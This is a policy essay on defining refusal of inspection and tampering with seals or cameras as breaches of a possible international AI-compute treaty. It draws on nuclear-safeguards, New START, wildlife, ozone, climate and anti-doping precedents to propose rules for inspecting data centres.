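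Iran's most serious objection, separate from the inspectors' safety, was that nobody could guarantee that information from inspections would not guide further attacks. The United States sits on the Board and would learn of it, Iran said in a statement before the November Board meeting, carried in the Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran also cited an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The fear is reasonable, because an inspector who confirmed where Iran's enriched uranium was would be giving a potential attacker the information it most wanted. The Board's resolution of November 2025 had requested reports that would include the uranium's locations, and the Board released the agency's February report to the public within a week of its date.

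A treaty can't accept this as grounds for refusal, though. Any state with a powerful enemy could invoke it indefinitely, and such states often have the strongest motives to build what the treaty forbids. The treaty could instead restrict who receives the details. Inspectors could tell the parties whether the stock matches the declaration and keep the locations within the secretariat.

By November 2026 Iran was refusing to discuss the return of inspectors while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also said it was committed to resuming safeguards once conditions permitted. The IAEA suggested "technical and gradual measures". On 29 November Eslami said that the agency could not demand inspections of attacked or threatened sites while it was unwilling to condemn the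 attacks. He called the suspension a wartime security measure unrelated to secrecy, according to *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026). This new condition is easier to judge than the argument about danger. An IAEA condemnation would not make a tunnel in Isfahan any safer, so a state that requires one before it admits inspectors is making a political demand.

### New START, 2022–23

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. On 8 August 2022, while they were discussing how to restart them, Russia told the United States that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection. It cited a provision of the treaty's protocol, which it read as allowing exemptions in exceptional cases.

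Russia mainly argued that inspections were no longer reciprocal. After the invasion of Ukraine, Western countries had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft and tightened their visa rules. Russia said this kept its inspectors from reaching the United States, while American inspectors could still reach Russia. The United States replied that its sanctions were compatible with the treaty and did not stop Russian inspectors from travelling.

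In January 2023 the State Department reported to Congress that Russia was not complying with the treaty because it had refused inspections and had failed to attend the treaty's consultative commission within the required time. Both grounds were procedural. The department said it could no longer establish that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022, but it did not find that Russia had exceeded the limit.

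On 21 February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits. His new reason was that Ukrainian drones had struck bases for Russia's strategic bombers. He accused the West of helping and called it absurd to let the same countries inspect such sites. This resembles Iran's argument about targeting. In June the United States revoked the visas of Russian inspectors as a countermeasure, so the obstacle Moscow had complained of now clearly existed. Inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

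Nobody outside the two governments was responsible for checking the original complaint, although it was easy to check. Russia could have named a team and a flight, and an outsider could have seen within days whether the visas and clearances arrived. If an AI treaty had its own secretariat, the secretariat could run that check. It could also send inspectors from third countries on aircraft that no party had banned, which would make a dispute over reciprocity less likely.

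### Sorting the excuses

Syria, Iran and Russia together used most of the excuses that a rule has to anticipate. An outsider could quickly settle one part of each case but would have to leave another part open.

| Excuse | Who used it | What an outsider could check within days | What would stay in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site is dangerous | Iran | Radiation, damage, and whether the inspectors' employer is willing to send them | Whether another attack is coming |
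| Inspection data could help an enemy | Iran, Russia | Who receives the inspectors' reports | Whether a recipient would misuse them |
| The site is secret | Syria, at Dair Alzour | Whether the party has offered another way to answer the inspectors' question | Whether the secret is real |
| The inspectors have no right to enter | Syria, Iran, Russia | Whether the site is on the party's own register | Rights at undeclared sites, and disputed exemptions |
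| The other side blocks our inspectors | Russia | Whether visas and flight clearances were issued | Whether an imbalance justifies refusal |
| The staff are unavailable | Syria | Whether the party has named a new date | Very little |

The third column mostly concerns documents and physical conditions, so it suits a rule. The fourth is largely about intentions and predictions, which a deadline won't settle. A rule is also much easier to apply to registered sites than to unregistered ones. In 1993, North Korea refused a special inspection of two undeclared sites that it described as military. An automatic trigger should probably apply only to sites on a party's own register, where the party has already accepted that inspectors may come.

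### What inspectors would need at a data centre

An inspector at a data centre has to find out whether the registered chips are there, whether any have been removed since the last visit, how cables connect them, and what they have been computing. The first three tasks involve looking at hardware. Only the last brings the inspector near *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which would let anyone who copied them run the model. It also brings the inspector near the data of any customers who rent the machines.

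Governments may have to rely mainly on physical inspections for some years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for governments to check each other's AI work and finds that most would need years of research before anyone could use them. One idea is to verify each chip's location by measuring how fast it responds to servers around the world. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras at the exits immediately, without such technology. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that more access can often substitute for immature tools.

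Inspectors could check one proposed limit on the connections between chips with physical access alone, by examining cables and network equipment without reading any code. In the proposal's example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to everything outside. The slow link can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when many groups of them train one model together.

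Finding out what the chips have computed is harder. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside measurements such as power use would expose a determined state, though they think temporary access to code would help. The MIRI draft suggests rerunning declared computations, but this would require a data centre that both sides trust with the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

*Managed access*, entry under agreed limits that protect secrets, suits these tasks fairly well. The IAEA's additional protocol already permits it to protect commercially sensitive information, provided inspectors can still get the answer they came for. At a data centre, the operator could switch off or cover every screen. Inspectors could leave their phones outside and use cameras and scanners that stay in the building. They would read hardware serial numbers and trace cables, so they would have no reason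 to connect anything to a machine that holds model weights.

Inspectors wouldn't need to see every chip. Suppose a party has registered 10,000 chips in one hall, moved 100 of them elsewhere and left dummies in their place. If inspectors check 300 positions at random, the chance that they miss every dummy is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. The operator doesn't learn which positions they will check until they are in the hall.

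The two sides could process the logs in a locked room, on a computer that both have examined. The operator loads its records of what ran on which chips, with customers' names replaced by numbers, and an agreed program adds up the operations in each job. The inspectors leave with the totals and a list of jobs that need explaining. If one customer's job is suspiciously large, they can request its code and view it in the same room. This is a known way to address an operator's objection that an inspection would expose trade secrets, though an inspector could still remember and leak what was on a screen.

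An operator could still obstruct inspectors by saying that a hall belongs to another tenant, that it is closed for maintenance, or that the only engineer with the password is away. The government is accountable for any such obstruction. It should pass a law before the treaty takes effect that allows inspectors into private data centres, so that it cannot use a company's objection as an excuse.

Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are strongly committed to cooperating. If that commitment fails, a treaty that relies heavily on visits may have few other ways to check compliance. In Iran, the IAEA saw from satellite images that vehicles regularly visited the tunnels where enriched uranium had been stored, but it couldn't confirm the purpose of activity at the bombed sites. Similarly, images of a data centre might show that its cooling system was running, but not whether its chips were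 serving customers or training a forbidden model.

### A definition of refusal

How long should the clock run? The IAEA's target for highly enriched uranium is to detect a diversion within a month. AI would need something faster, because on the figures behind the MIRI draft 1,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in about 12 days. Concealment could be quicker still. A crew could probably remove 1,000 chips, or 125 servers with eight chips each, in a few days, and an operator can delete logs in minutes. No practical notice period protects the logs. A limit of three days would at least make it hard to empty a hall or complete a run while the government was considering its reply. The main rule could then be short:

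> A party has refused an inspection of a registered site if the inspectors have not been able to begin every activity listed in the notice within 72 hours after the party received it.

Under this wording, nobody has to interpret a letter. It covers the unissued visa and the locked room, since in both cases the inspectors haven't begun. It also covers a party that admits inspectors to every building and withholds the documents, as long as the notice listed the documents. Four events would stop the clock:

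- The party names a new time within the following 48 hours. It can do this once per inspection.
- The secretariat postpones or abandons the visit itself.
- A physical obstacle, such as a flood or a closed airport, blocks the route, and the secretariat can confirm it.
- A safety assessor, whom the parties appointed in advance, finds the site too dangerous for inspectors.

An obstacle or danger should excuse a party only from the parts of an inspection that it prevents, and the assessor should review the danger every week. Trade secrets would not count as an excuse, because managed access deals with them. If the two sides can't agree at the gate on limits on access, the inspectors' proposal should apply that day, and the party can complain afterwards. Legal objections and grievances about reciprocity would also go to a complaints procedure while the inspection went ahead.

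Syria's conduct in February 2010 would have counted as a refusal on the third day unless Syria had named a date. Russia's exemption of all its bases would also have counted as a refusal, whether or not its complaint about visas was justified. Russia would have argued, however, that the treaty allowed the exemption, so an AI treaty should not include a general right to exempt sites.

Iran is the hard case. In the summer of 2025 the clock would not have started, because the IAEA had withdrawn its own staff. In February 2026 a careful assessor might well have judged, correctly, that the bombed sites were too dangerous. Iran would still have been in breach for withholding the written report and the meeting in Tehran, if the notice had listed them. The two undamaged sites that it kept "under consideration" would have counted as refused, then as opened about two weeks later. Its demand for a condemnation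 in November would not have been a valid excuse.

A real danger can keep inspectors out for months, and during that time the other parties know no more about the site than if its owner had refused entry. If an excuse has paused the deadline for 30 days, the secretariat should record that it is unable to verify the site, without assigning blame. Anti-doping rules are stricter, and can punish an athlete who refuses a test as severely as one who fails it, but athletes do not usually face dangers such as an air strike, which can justify delaying an inspection.

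## Broken seals and disabled monitoring equipment

Inspectors can't be at every site all year, so they use seals and cameras to find out what happened while they were away. Broken seals and dead cameras are appealing as automatic triggers because inspectors can photograph them, but how well they work depends mostly on whether the party admits to breaking the seal or disabling the camera.

### How the IAEA uses seals and cameras

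A seal must record "in some permanent and unambiguous manner" that access occurred, but it need not prevent access, according to *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group. Anyone with wire cutters can open most IAEA seals in a second, but closing one again without inspectors noticing is supposed to be difficult.

The agency's standard metal seal is a copper and brass capsule the size of a coin. Inspectors run a wire through the latch of a container or door and snap a copper cap over the ends, and nobody can reuse the seal, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Each seal has its own number and internal markings, which the agency records beforehand and compares when the seal comes back. This kind of seal shows that somebody opened it since the last visit, but not when. Electronic seals, which typically send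 light through a loop of optical fibre, also log the time of a break. This makes them much more useful for a trigger, because an official can compare the time with a maintenance log.

Monitoring equipment needs protection too. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) covers housings that reveal interference with the equipment inside. The IAEA keeps its newer cameras in such housings, with batteries that can run them for long periods if the power fails. The cameras can film an operation that takes weeks, such as refuelling a reactor, and inspectors then check whether the operator did what it had declared. Some cameras send encrypted data to the agency, while others store it until inspectors visit.

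At the end of 2024, the IAEA had 1,359 cameras running or ready to use at 231 facilities in 33 states and Taiwan. It shared another 411 cameras owned by national or regional authorities, and it received data remotely from 167 facilities. In 2024, its staff checked about 25,800 seals.

### Continuity of knowledge

Suppose inspectors measure the uranium in 40 containers in January and seal each one. If every seal is intact in July, they can still rely on the January measurements. Inspectors call this unbroken record *continuity of knowledge*. Georgia Tech's *This travel case holds a toolkit containing equipment for inspecting nuclear facilities* describes it as a chain of verification over time, which is lost when someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras.

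If the seal on a container is broken, inspectors can measure its contents again. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that the IAEA often responds to ambiguous findings by re-establishing a facility's whole inventory, which is slow and costly. A new inventory shows what is in the building today, but not whether the container was in another building earlier or what a machine made while its camera was off.

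This problem would be worse for AI. Inspectors can detect that uranium has been taken from a container by measuring what is left, but a forbidden training run leaves every chip in place, so a recount would not reveal it. The best evidence of what the chips had computed would be in logs that the operator could have deleted. A 12-day gap in monitoring could be long enough to hide a forbidden run on 1,000 chips.

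### Open removal in North Korea and Iran

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea froze its reactor and plutonium facilities at Yongbyon, and the IAEA monitored the freeze with seals and cameras. In November 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of having a secret uranium enrichment programme, the United States and its partners decided to stop the fuel oil deliveries it received in return for the freeze. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart the reactor to generate electricity, and it asked the IAEA to remove its equipment. About ten days later it began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras itself at the reactor, a pond with about 8,000 spent fuel rods, and the plant that could extract plutonium from them. It made the inspectors leave by the end of the month, and in January it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It later said that it had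 reprocessed all the rods, and it tested a nuclear device in October 2006.

Nobody has filled the gap since. Inspectors returned in 2007, and in 2008 North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records, but the two governments never agreed on how to verify its account. North Korea expelled the inspectors again in 2009. Outsiders now depend on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic data, according to Georgia Tech.

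Iran's removal of seals in January 2006 was more orderly. The seals were on centrifuge equipment and material at Natanz and two other sites, where the IAEA used them to monitor a pause in enrichment that Iran had agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Iran told the IAEA on 3 January that it would resume research, and a week later it removed the seals in front of the agency's inspectors.

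In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The agency's Board had just criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warned that within three or four weeks the agency would be unable to maintain continuity of knowledge. The agency later reported that it had permanently lost that continuity for Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, some centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium concentrate. Iran has sometimes let the agency reinstall cameras, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* reported of one deal, but reinstalled cameras can't show what happened while they were gone.

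In all three cases, everyone knew what had happened and who had done it, but it was less clear whether Iran's two actions were breaches. Iran called its pause in enrichment voluntary, and it argued that it had to allow the 27 cameras only under the 2015 deal, which the United States had left in 2018. It kept about 40 other cameras that it accepted under its safeguards agreement. Iran's position had some merit, because the equipment in both cases went beyond what that agreement required.

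ESARDA's *Containment and Surveillance* (2021), from the European association for safeguards research, explains that the safeguards agreement covering much of the European Union lets the IAEA apply its seals where side agreements specify them. To avoid disputes about which devices are covered, an AI treaty could require a register of every seal, camera and sensor, and bar their removal without the secretariat's written consent. Open removal would then probably be the safest procedural breach to penalise automatically. The party has acted deliberately and often announces the removal in advance, so false alarms should be rare.

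### When nobody admits to it

Perhaps more often, an inspector finds a frayed wire or four hours of missing video, and the party says, perhaps truthfully, that it knows nothing about it. Seals wear out, and forklifts can damage them. An inspector may have closed a seal badly on the previous visit, or a technician may have unplugged the wrong cable. The IAEA's glossary therefore treats evidence of tampering as only a possible anomaly.

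An intact seal isn't conclusive either, since tests have found seals fallible. Specialists writing for the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, objected that seals designed for domestic security, including the IAEA's metal seal, are often used for treaty monitoring with little or no modification. In domestic use, a plant's owner normally wants the seal to work, and the threat is a thief or a dishonest employee. Under a treaty, the owner itself may be cheating, and may have months of privacy and a government laboratory to help it defeat the seal. A trigger based on broken seals will therefore miss some of the most capable cheats, and it will also catch parties that break seals by accident, such as with a forklift.

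Outsiders can also sabotage monitoring equipment. In June 2021 an attack, which Iran blamed on Israel, damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts. Iran then removed the four IAEA cameras there. When it showed them to inspectors that September, one was in pieces, another was badly damaged, and the recording from the destroyed camera was missing. The attack could have destroyed the recording, or Iran could have kept it, either to investigate the attack or to hide what the workshop had been making. Inspectors couldn't tell which from the damage alone, and by then Iran had held the equipment for more than two months.

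An automatic penalty would also create a new motive for sabotage. If one broken seal were enough to suspend a country's chip imports, a rival government could trigger the suspension by bribing a cleaner to break one.

### Proposals for data centres

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that inspectors could eventually check whether anyone has tampered with AI chips or with features built into them, such as location tracking. They would compare their findings with the data centres' reports on how customers had used the chips.

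Baker and colleagues suggest cameras that would reveal tampering and that inspectors would check on site, as the IAEA does. Data centres already have security cameras, so operators would be used to the idea. Inspectors would also compare the building with its declared design, including during construction, to check for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues treat both measures as supplements, because each is limited in scope or a determined state could get around it.

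Baker and colleagues' main technical proposals rely on separate devices that would monitor the chips. Some would record samples of the data passing between servers or chips, and others would measure things like power use. These devices would sit in tamper-evident enclosures, and inspectors would routinely open some at random. Tamper-proof enclosures, which would prevent interference altogether, are much harder to build. Baker and colleagues concede that even dedicated security hardware has a poor record, and much of what they propose still needs development and testing.

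The host country has reason to open the monitoring devices on its chips, because they might also be used for spying. Baker and colleagues would therefore let the data centre's owner examine a random sample for hidden functions. This is sensible, but a broken enclosure could then result from an inspection that the treaty allows, so the secretariat has to choose the sample with the owner and record which devices they open.

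Random checks also produce false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary handling damages one enclosure in 200. An inspector who examines 300 at an honest site would then have about a 78% chance of finding at least one that looks suspicious.

### A worked example: repairs at an honest site

The IAEA's seals mostly stay closed for long periods, but technicians at a busy data centre have to open servers to repair them. The results below are for an imaginary site with 100,000 chips and a seal on every server, where 5% of the chips need repair each year, one at a time. The 5% is an assumption, not a measured failure rate, and the results rise or fall in proportion to it. Repairs to fans, cables and power supplies would add more openings.

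Technicians at this single site would then open servers 5,000 times a year, or about 14 times a day. That is nearly a fifth of the number of seals that the IAEA checked worldwide in 2024. If technicians logged one opening in 1,000 incorrectly, perhaps by entering the wrong server number, five seals a year would be broken with no matching entry in the log. An honest and careful site would therefore appear to be tampering with servers.

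A second person could catch most of these errors. If a secretariat employee watches each repair and keeps a separate log, an opening looks like tampering only when both logs are wrong. If their errors were independent, this would happen about once in 200 years. In practice, the two would sometimes copy the same wrong number from the same label. If the witness missed one in ten of the technician's errors, the site would have one unexplained opening every two years.

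| Logging at the honest site | Unexplained openings per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of three or more in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician only | 5 | 99% | 88% |
| Technician and witness, who misses a tenth of the errors | 0.5 | 39% | 1.4% |
| Technician and witness, with independent errors | 0.005 | 0.5% | Practically zero |

The table assumes that one error doesn't make another more likely. That would be false of a badly trained night shift, which could make several errors in the same month. Still, a trigger that required three unexplained openings would work tolerably well with two logs but be nearly useless with one.

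Witnessing repairs is practical at a site this large. If each one took 20 minutes, 14 a day would take a witness under five hours. A site with 1,000 chips would have about one repair a week, too few to justify a resident witness. It could save its repairs for a fixed day each month, or do them in front of a camera that the secretariat controls.

An operator could also use repairs as cover for diverting working chips. Over a year, technicians at the imaginary site would remove 5,000 supposedly broken chips from their servers. If a fifth of them actually worked, the operator could build a secret 1,000-chip cluster without leaving any broken seal unexplained. The log should therefore record the serial number of every chip that goes in or comes out, and removed chips should stay in a sealed store until an inspector has seen them destroyed or returned to the manufacturer.

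### Which events should count

The number of unexplained events that a treaty can tolerate depends on what the seal protects. Two unexplained server openings give a cheating party access to 16 chips at most, at eight chips per server. To reach 1,000 chips this way it would have to open 125 servers, far more than a threshold of three would allow. A seal on the door of a chip store is different, because one opening could release everything inside, and one opening of a camera's recorder could erase a month of video. For those, a single unexplained event should be enough. The rule could read:

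> A party is in breach if it removes, disables or obstructs a registered seal, camera or sensor without the secretariat's written consent. An opening is unexplained if the logs and video still do not account for it seven days after the secretariat asks for an explanation. A party is also in breach if there is one unexplained opening of a hall, chip store or recorder, or if there are three unexplained openings of servers at the same site within twelve months.

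The secretariat would consent in advance to scheduled repairs and to the owner's agreed checks for spying. A fire crew couldn't wait for written consent, so the rule needs an exception for emergencies, with a report due within 24 hours.

The second sentence of the rule applies no matter who opened the seal, so the rule still needs a safeguard against sabotage. An event should not count as a trigger if the party reports the damage within 24 hours of discovering it, leaves the equipment where it is, and lets inspectors recount the chips within 72 hours. An innocent government can do all of this without finding the culprit. The secretariat would still record that it could not verify the site for the period of the gap. A cheating government could blame saboteurs each time, so after a second such report the secretariat should be able to add cameras and post its own staff at the site.

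Iran would have lost this protection at Karaj by removing the cameras and keeping them until September, regardless of who attacked the workshop. North Korea would have been in breach when it cut the first seal, and so would Iran in 2006 and 2022, provided the equipment was on the register.

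## Treaties and rules that already penalise missing reports and refused tests

Several treaties on wildlife and pollution already penalise missing reports, and sports bodies penalise athletes who miss or refuse drug tests. Some of these rules have been in use for more than twenty years.

| Regime | Event | Who confirms it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITES (wildlife trade) | No annual report for three consecutive years, without adequate justification | A committee of governments, using the secretariat's records | 60 days to file, then a recommendation that other parties stop trading with it in listed species |
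| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | No data within nine months of the end of the year | An Implementation Committee, then all the parties | A public record of non-compliance until the data arrive |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | A late or seriously defective emissions inventory | Expert reviewers, then the Enforcement Branch | Suspension from emissions trading until the party fixes the problem |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | A missing pledge or mandatory report | A committee of experts | Talks, advice and, at most, published findings of fact |
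| Anti-doping, whereabouts | Three missed tests or filing failures in 12 months | The testing body, then a tribunal | A two-year ban, which the tribunal can cut to one |
| Anti-doping, refusal | Evading or refusing a test without compelling justification | The testing body, then a tribunal | Normally a four-year ban, as for deliberate doping |

### CITES and the missing annual report

CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, requires each party to report its trade in listed animals and plants for the previous calendar year by 31 October. If a party fails to report for three years in a row, the Standing Committee, which runs the treaty between its conferences, can determine that it had no adequate justification. The party then has 60 days to submit all the missing reports. If it doesn't, the secretariat publishes the recommendation to suspend trade without needing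 another decision from the committee.

This was the rule after the treaty's 2022 conference. The *Rapports nationaux* entry in ECOLEX, an environmental law database, lists a newer revision, so anyone copying the wording should start from that one.

The committee used the rule at three meetings between 2018 and 2023. CITES's *National reports* (2022) gives the results of the first meeting, and CITES's *Submission of annual reports* (2023) and CITES's *Submission of annual reports* (2025) cover the other two.

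| Committee meeting | Parties named | Filed within 60 days | Suspended | How long the suspension lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | 9 | 6 | Solomon Islands, Iceland, Saint Kitts and Nevis | 4 days, 12 days, 12 days |
| March 2022 | 11 | 8 | Chad, Libya, São Tomé and Príncipe | 3 weeks, 15 months, 34 months |
| November 2023 | 11 | 8 | Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Brunei, Somalia | Less than a day, 46 days, still in force in early 2025 |

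Of the 31 parties that the committee named, 22 filed in time and another six filed within seven weeks after their trade was suspended. That is a good result for a rule that only requires the secretariat to send a few letters. In February 2025, CITES (2025) recorded a decision to start the same process against up to six more parties.

The threat seems to prompt parties to file even before the committee meets. Ahead of the March 2022 meeting, the secretariat circulated a list of 21 parties that had missed three years of reports. Ten of them sent reports between 11 January and 2 March, according to CITES's table of filing dates, which took them off the list before the committee made its decision. No regular deadline fell in those weeks, so the approaching meeting is the most likely explanation. In autumn 2023, nine of 20 parties on a warning list filed between 3 October and 7 November, but this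 is weaker evidence because the regular deadline of 31 October fell within that period.

The rule has not made parties report on time. Iceland regained its trade in January 2019 by sending its overdue reports. It then filed nothing for three years, until it was on the list again, and sent four years' reports on 24 February 2022, less than two weeks before the meeting. Papua New Guinea, also named in 2018, sent three reports on one day in 2021 and two on one day in 2023. Of the nine parties named in 2018, only Saint Kitts and Nevis filed on time for each of the next four years. A government can avoid the penalty indefinitely by sending its overdue reports every third year, and some governments appear to have realised this.

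Another gap appears in the case of the United States, whose reports for 2019, 2020 and 2021 arrived about 22, 20 and 12 months late. The rule applies to a party that fails for three consecutive years to report "within the deadline", so read literally, it covered the United States, unless the country had extensions. The committee did not name it. The secretariat lists parties whose reports are still missing, and the United States never had three missing at once. This may be a sensible way to apply the rule, but it does not quite match the rule's wording.

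Some countries, though, barely respond to the penalty. CITES's *Reissue of a recommendation to suspend trade* (2006) records that the secretariat published suspensions in December 2002 for eight countries that had failed to report, and withdrew all but Somalia's the following year. Afghanistan and Djibouti were among the seven whose suspensions were withdrawn, but both later stopped reporting again. By early 2025 Afghanistan had been under a new suspension for more than eleven years and Djibouti for seven. Somalia cleared its overdue reports in 2018 and was suspended again in January 2024. The threat of suspension can't make a country report if its wildlife office has lost its staff in a war, and a country that exports few listed species loses little by staying suspended.

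### How much force a CITES suspension has

A CITES suspension is only a recommendation. Scanlon, a former head of the CITES secretariat, pointed out in January 2024 that the convention does not oblige the other parties to follow it. They are expected to, and some do so strictly. When the secretariat reissued its recommendation on Somalia in 2006, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service stopped imports and exports of listed specimens and warned that it could seize shipments. But at the treaty's conference in late 2025, the United States proposed amending the compliance procedures to state that the committee's recommendations are non-binding, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 November* (2025). The conference asked the committee to look for better ways to handle compliance generally.

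Even the scope of a suspension can be unclear. The committee's November 2023 decision covered "any trade" in listed species, but the notice applying it to Somalia, CITES's *Recommendation to suspend trade for non-submission of annual reports* (2024), covered only commercial trade. The two texts therefore differ on whether the suspension covers non-commercial trade, such as the loan of a specimen to a museum.

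The complaint that CITES is unfair is mostly about which countries are punished. Early in 2023, all 31 suspensions in force were against developing countries, for reasons that included weak national laws as well as missing reports. Christina Voigt, a law professor who then co-chaired the Paris Agreement's compliance committee, reported this figure with Scanlon. They called the treaty's use of its compliance measures inconsistent and sometimes arbitrary, but still thought the measures had brought compliance much faster than would otherwise have happened.

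Scanlon later criticised the November 2023 meeting over due process and disputed findings of fact. His examples were British peregrine falcons, Asian elephants imported into China and the origin of breeding animals in the EU. Each required a judgement about whether trade had been lawful, and none concerned an annual report. This gives some support to the idea that a missing document causes fewer arguments than a suspected violation, although Scanlon wasn't comparing the two.

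A country can also file its reports without helping wildlife. *Holding governments accountable for their commitments*, a case study of seahorses under the CITES review of heavy trade in particular species, found that the review was not improving implementation as intended. The study's first recommendation was to ask for meaningful action instead of accepting outputs such as reports. This review is separate from the annual-report rule, but any trigger that rewards paperwork can fail in the same way.

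### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, requires its 198 parties to report each year's production and trade data by 30 September of the following year. Nearly all report on time or soon after. On 31 October 2025 only Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and São Tomé and Príncipe had still not reported. The parties stated in a decision, published by the Ozone Secretariat, that the missing reports place these four in non-compliance with their reporting duty until they send the data, and nobody has to show that they are hiding anything.

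The finding carries no penalty itself, but it puts the party on the agenda of the Implementation Committee, a group of ten governments that hears explanations and recommends what to do. The full meeting of the parties can offer help, issue a caution or suspend rights under the treaty, so a serious penalty requires a political decision.

Putting a party on the committee's agenda usually seems to be enough to get it to report. At its 74th meeting, the committee had at least seven parties to follow up with over missing data, including North Korea, according to the Ozone Secretariat. By the 75th, in autumn 2025, only Côte d'Ivoire was left, presumably because the rest had reported. The committee took up the four new cases at its 76th meeting. Iceland was listed at both the 74th and 76th meetings, as it had been at CITES. Poverty can't explain Iceland's missing reports, which are probably due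 to a small administration that files when reminded.

Developing countries have a further reason to report, because the Multilateral Fund helps pay for their move away from the controlled chemicals and uses their data to plan that help. In a 2025 decision, the parties noted that early reports make the fund's work much easier, and 74 parties had filed by the end of June, three months before the deadline. The fund also trains the people who fill in the forms. At a session before a May 2026 deadline for a separate set of data, staff explained common errors and showed national offices how to use a new online portal, according to the trade publication Refindustry.

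Reports can be wrong even when nearly all of them are submitted. In 2024 the environmental group NRDC described an unexpected gap between the emissions of HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, that countries reported and those that instruments measured in the atmosphere. Checking whether reports arrived on time would not have revealed this gap. Anyone can sample the atmosphere to check reports under the ozone treaty, but air samples can't reveal undeclared AI training runs.

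The committee also depends on governments to fill its seats. A dispute over who should represent Eastern Europe on it held up the parties' meeting in November 2025, IISD reported. The parties had to hold an extraordinary meeting in Bangkok the following July to decide the remaining seats. An AI treaty that needs a committee to confirm each breach could face similar delays, and the party about to be judged would have a motive to cause them.

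### Kyoto's Enforcement Branch

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for industrialised countries and let them trade emission units, each worth a tonne of carbon dioxide. To trade, a country needed a working national system for estimating its emissions, an electronic registry and an acceptable annual inventory. The protocol set these conditions because nobody can tell whether a country has spare units to sell unless the country knows how much it emits.

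Some of the tests were close to mechanical. A country failed if it submitted its inventory more than six weeks late. Where data were missing or poor, expert reviewers could substitute a cautious estimate of their own, and the country also failed if this raised its total by more than 7% in a single year. The reviewers passed unresolved problems to the Enforcement Branch, whose ten members were elected to serve as individuals. The country under review could not veto the branch's decisions, which required a three-quarters majority overall, a majority of the members from industrialised countries and a majority of the rest.

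Greece was the first to lose its trading rights, in April 2008. Reviewers who visited Athens had found that a change in the institutions responsible for the inventory had made the national system unreliable. Greece had to submit a plan, carry it out and pass another review, and the branch restored its rights in November. The branch later suspended Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania. All of them regained their rights, most within a year. Croatia took more than two years, but its dispute was over how many units it should have been allotted, which it couldn't resolve by improving its bookkeeping.

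Several of these governments had a strong financial reason to hurry. Industry in Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania had shrunk after 1990, leaving them with surplus units that they couldn't sell while suspended. This is probably the best precedent for a procedural trigger in any treaty, because the suspension withheld something the government wanted, was logically connected to the defect, and ended when the defect was fixed. The branch also didn't have to accuse anyone of exceeding an emission limit.

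Six suspensions is a small number, and all involved small or middling powers. The United States never joined Kyoto. Canada, heading for emissions far above its limit, announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw, and left a year later. A country that exceeded its limit lost 1.3 tonnes of its next period's allowance for every excess tonne, but this penalty had no effect on a country that had left.

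### The Paris Agreement's committee

Governments chose a much softer procedure for the Paris Agreement, adopted in 2015. Its committee must take up a case when a party has not submitted its climate pledge or certain mandatory reports, even without a complaint or the party's consent. In that respect the trigger is more automatic than the one in CITES. But the committee has to be "facilitative" and non-punitive. According to Voigt and Scanlon, it can recommend an action plan, for instance, or as a last resort publish findings of fact about the party. The agreement provides no trade sanctions, and the drafters relied on parties' concern for their reputation.

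Concern for reputation was not enough to get the last round of Paris Agreement pledges in on time. Only about a dozen of the 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline, although many more filed later that year. Being late is not very embarrassing when nearly everyone is late. The four stragglers under the Montreal Protocol are much easier to shame, because the other 194 parties have met their obligations.

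The Paris Agreement therefore shows that automatic procedures can fail when they lead to no penalty. A penalty would not necessarily have fixed the problem, because a climate pledge can require a government to settle its energy policy, while an ozone report mostly requires adding up trade records. An AI treaty's chip register would be more like the ozone report.

### Missed and refused drug tests

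Anti-doping bodies punish procedural failures more harshly than any of these treaties do. The rules below come from the 2021 World Anti-Doping Code, which a revised Code will replace on 1 January 2027.

Leading athletes must report every quarter where they will live and train, and name a place and a 60-minute period each day when drug testers can find them. A *whereabouts failure* is either a missed test in that period or information that is late, incomplete or wrong. One or two failures bring no ban, but three within 12 months are a violation, whether or not the athlete has ever doped. After each failure, the testing body must notify the athlete and consider any explanation. It presumes the athlete was negligent, which the athlete can try to disprove.

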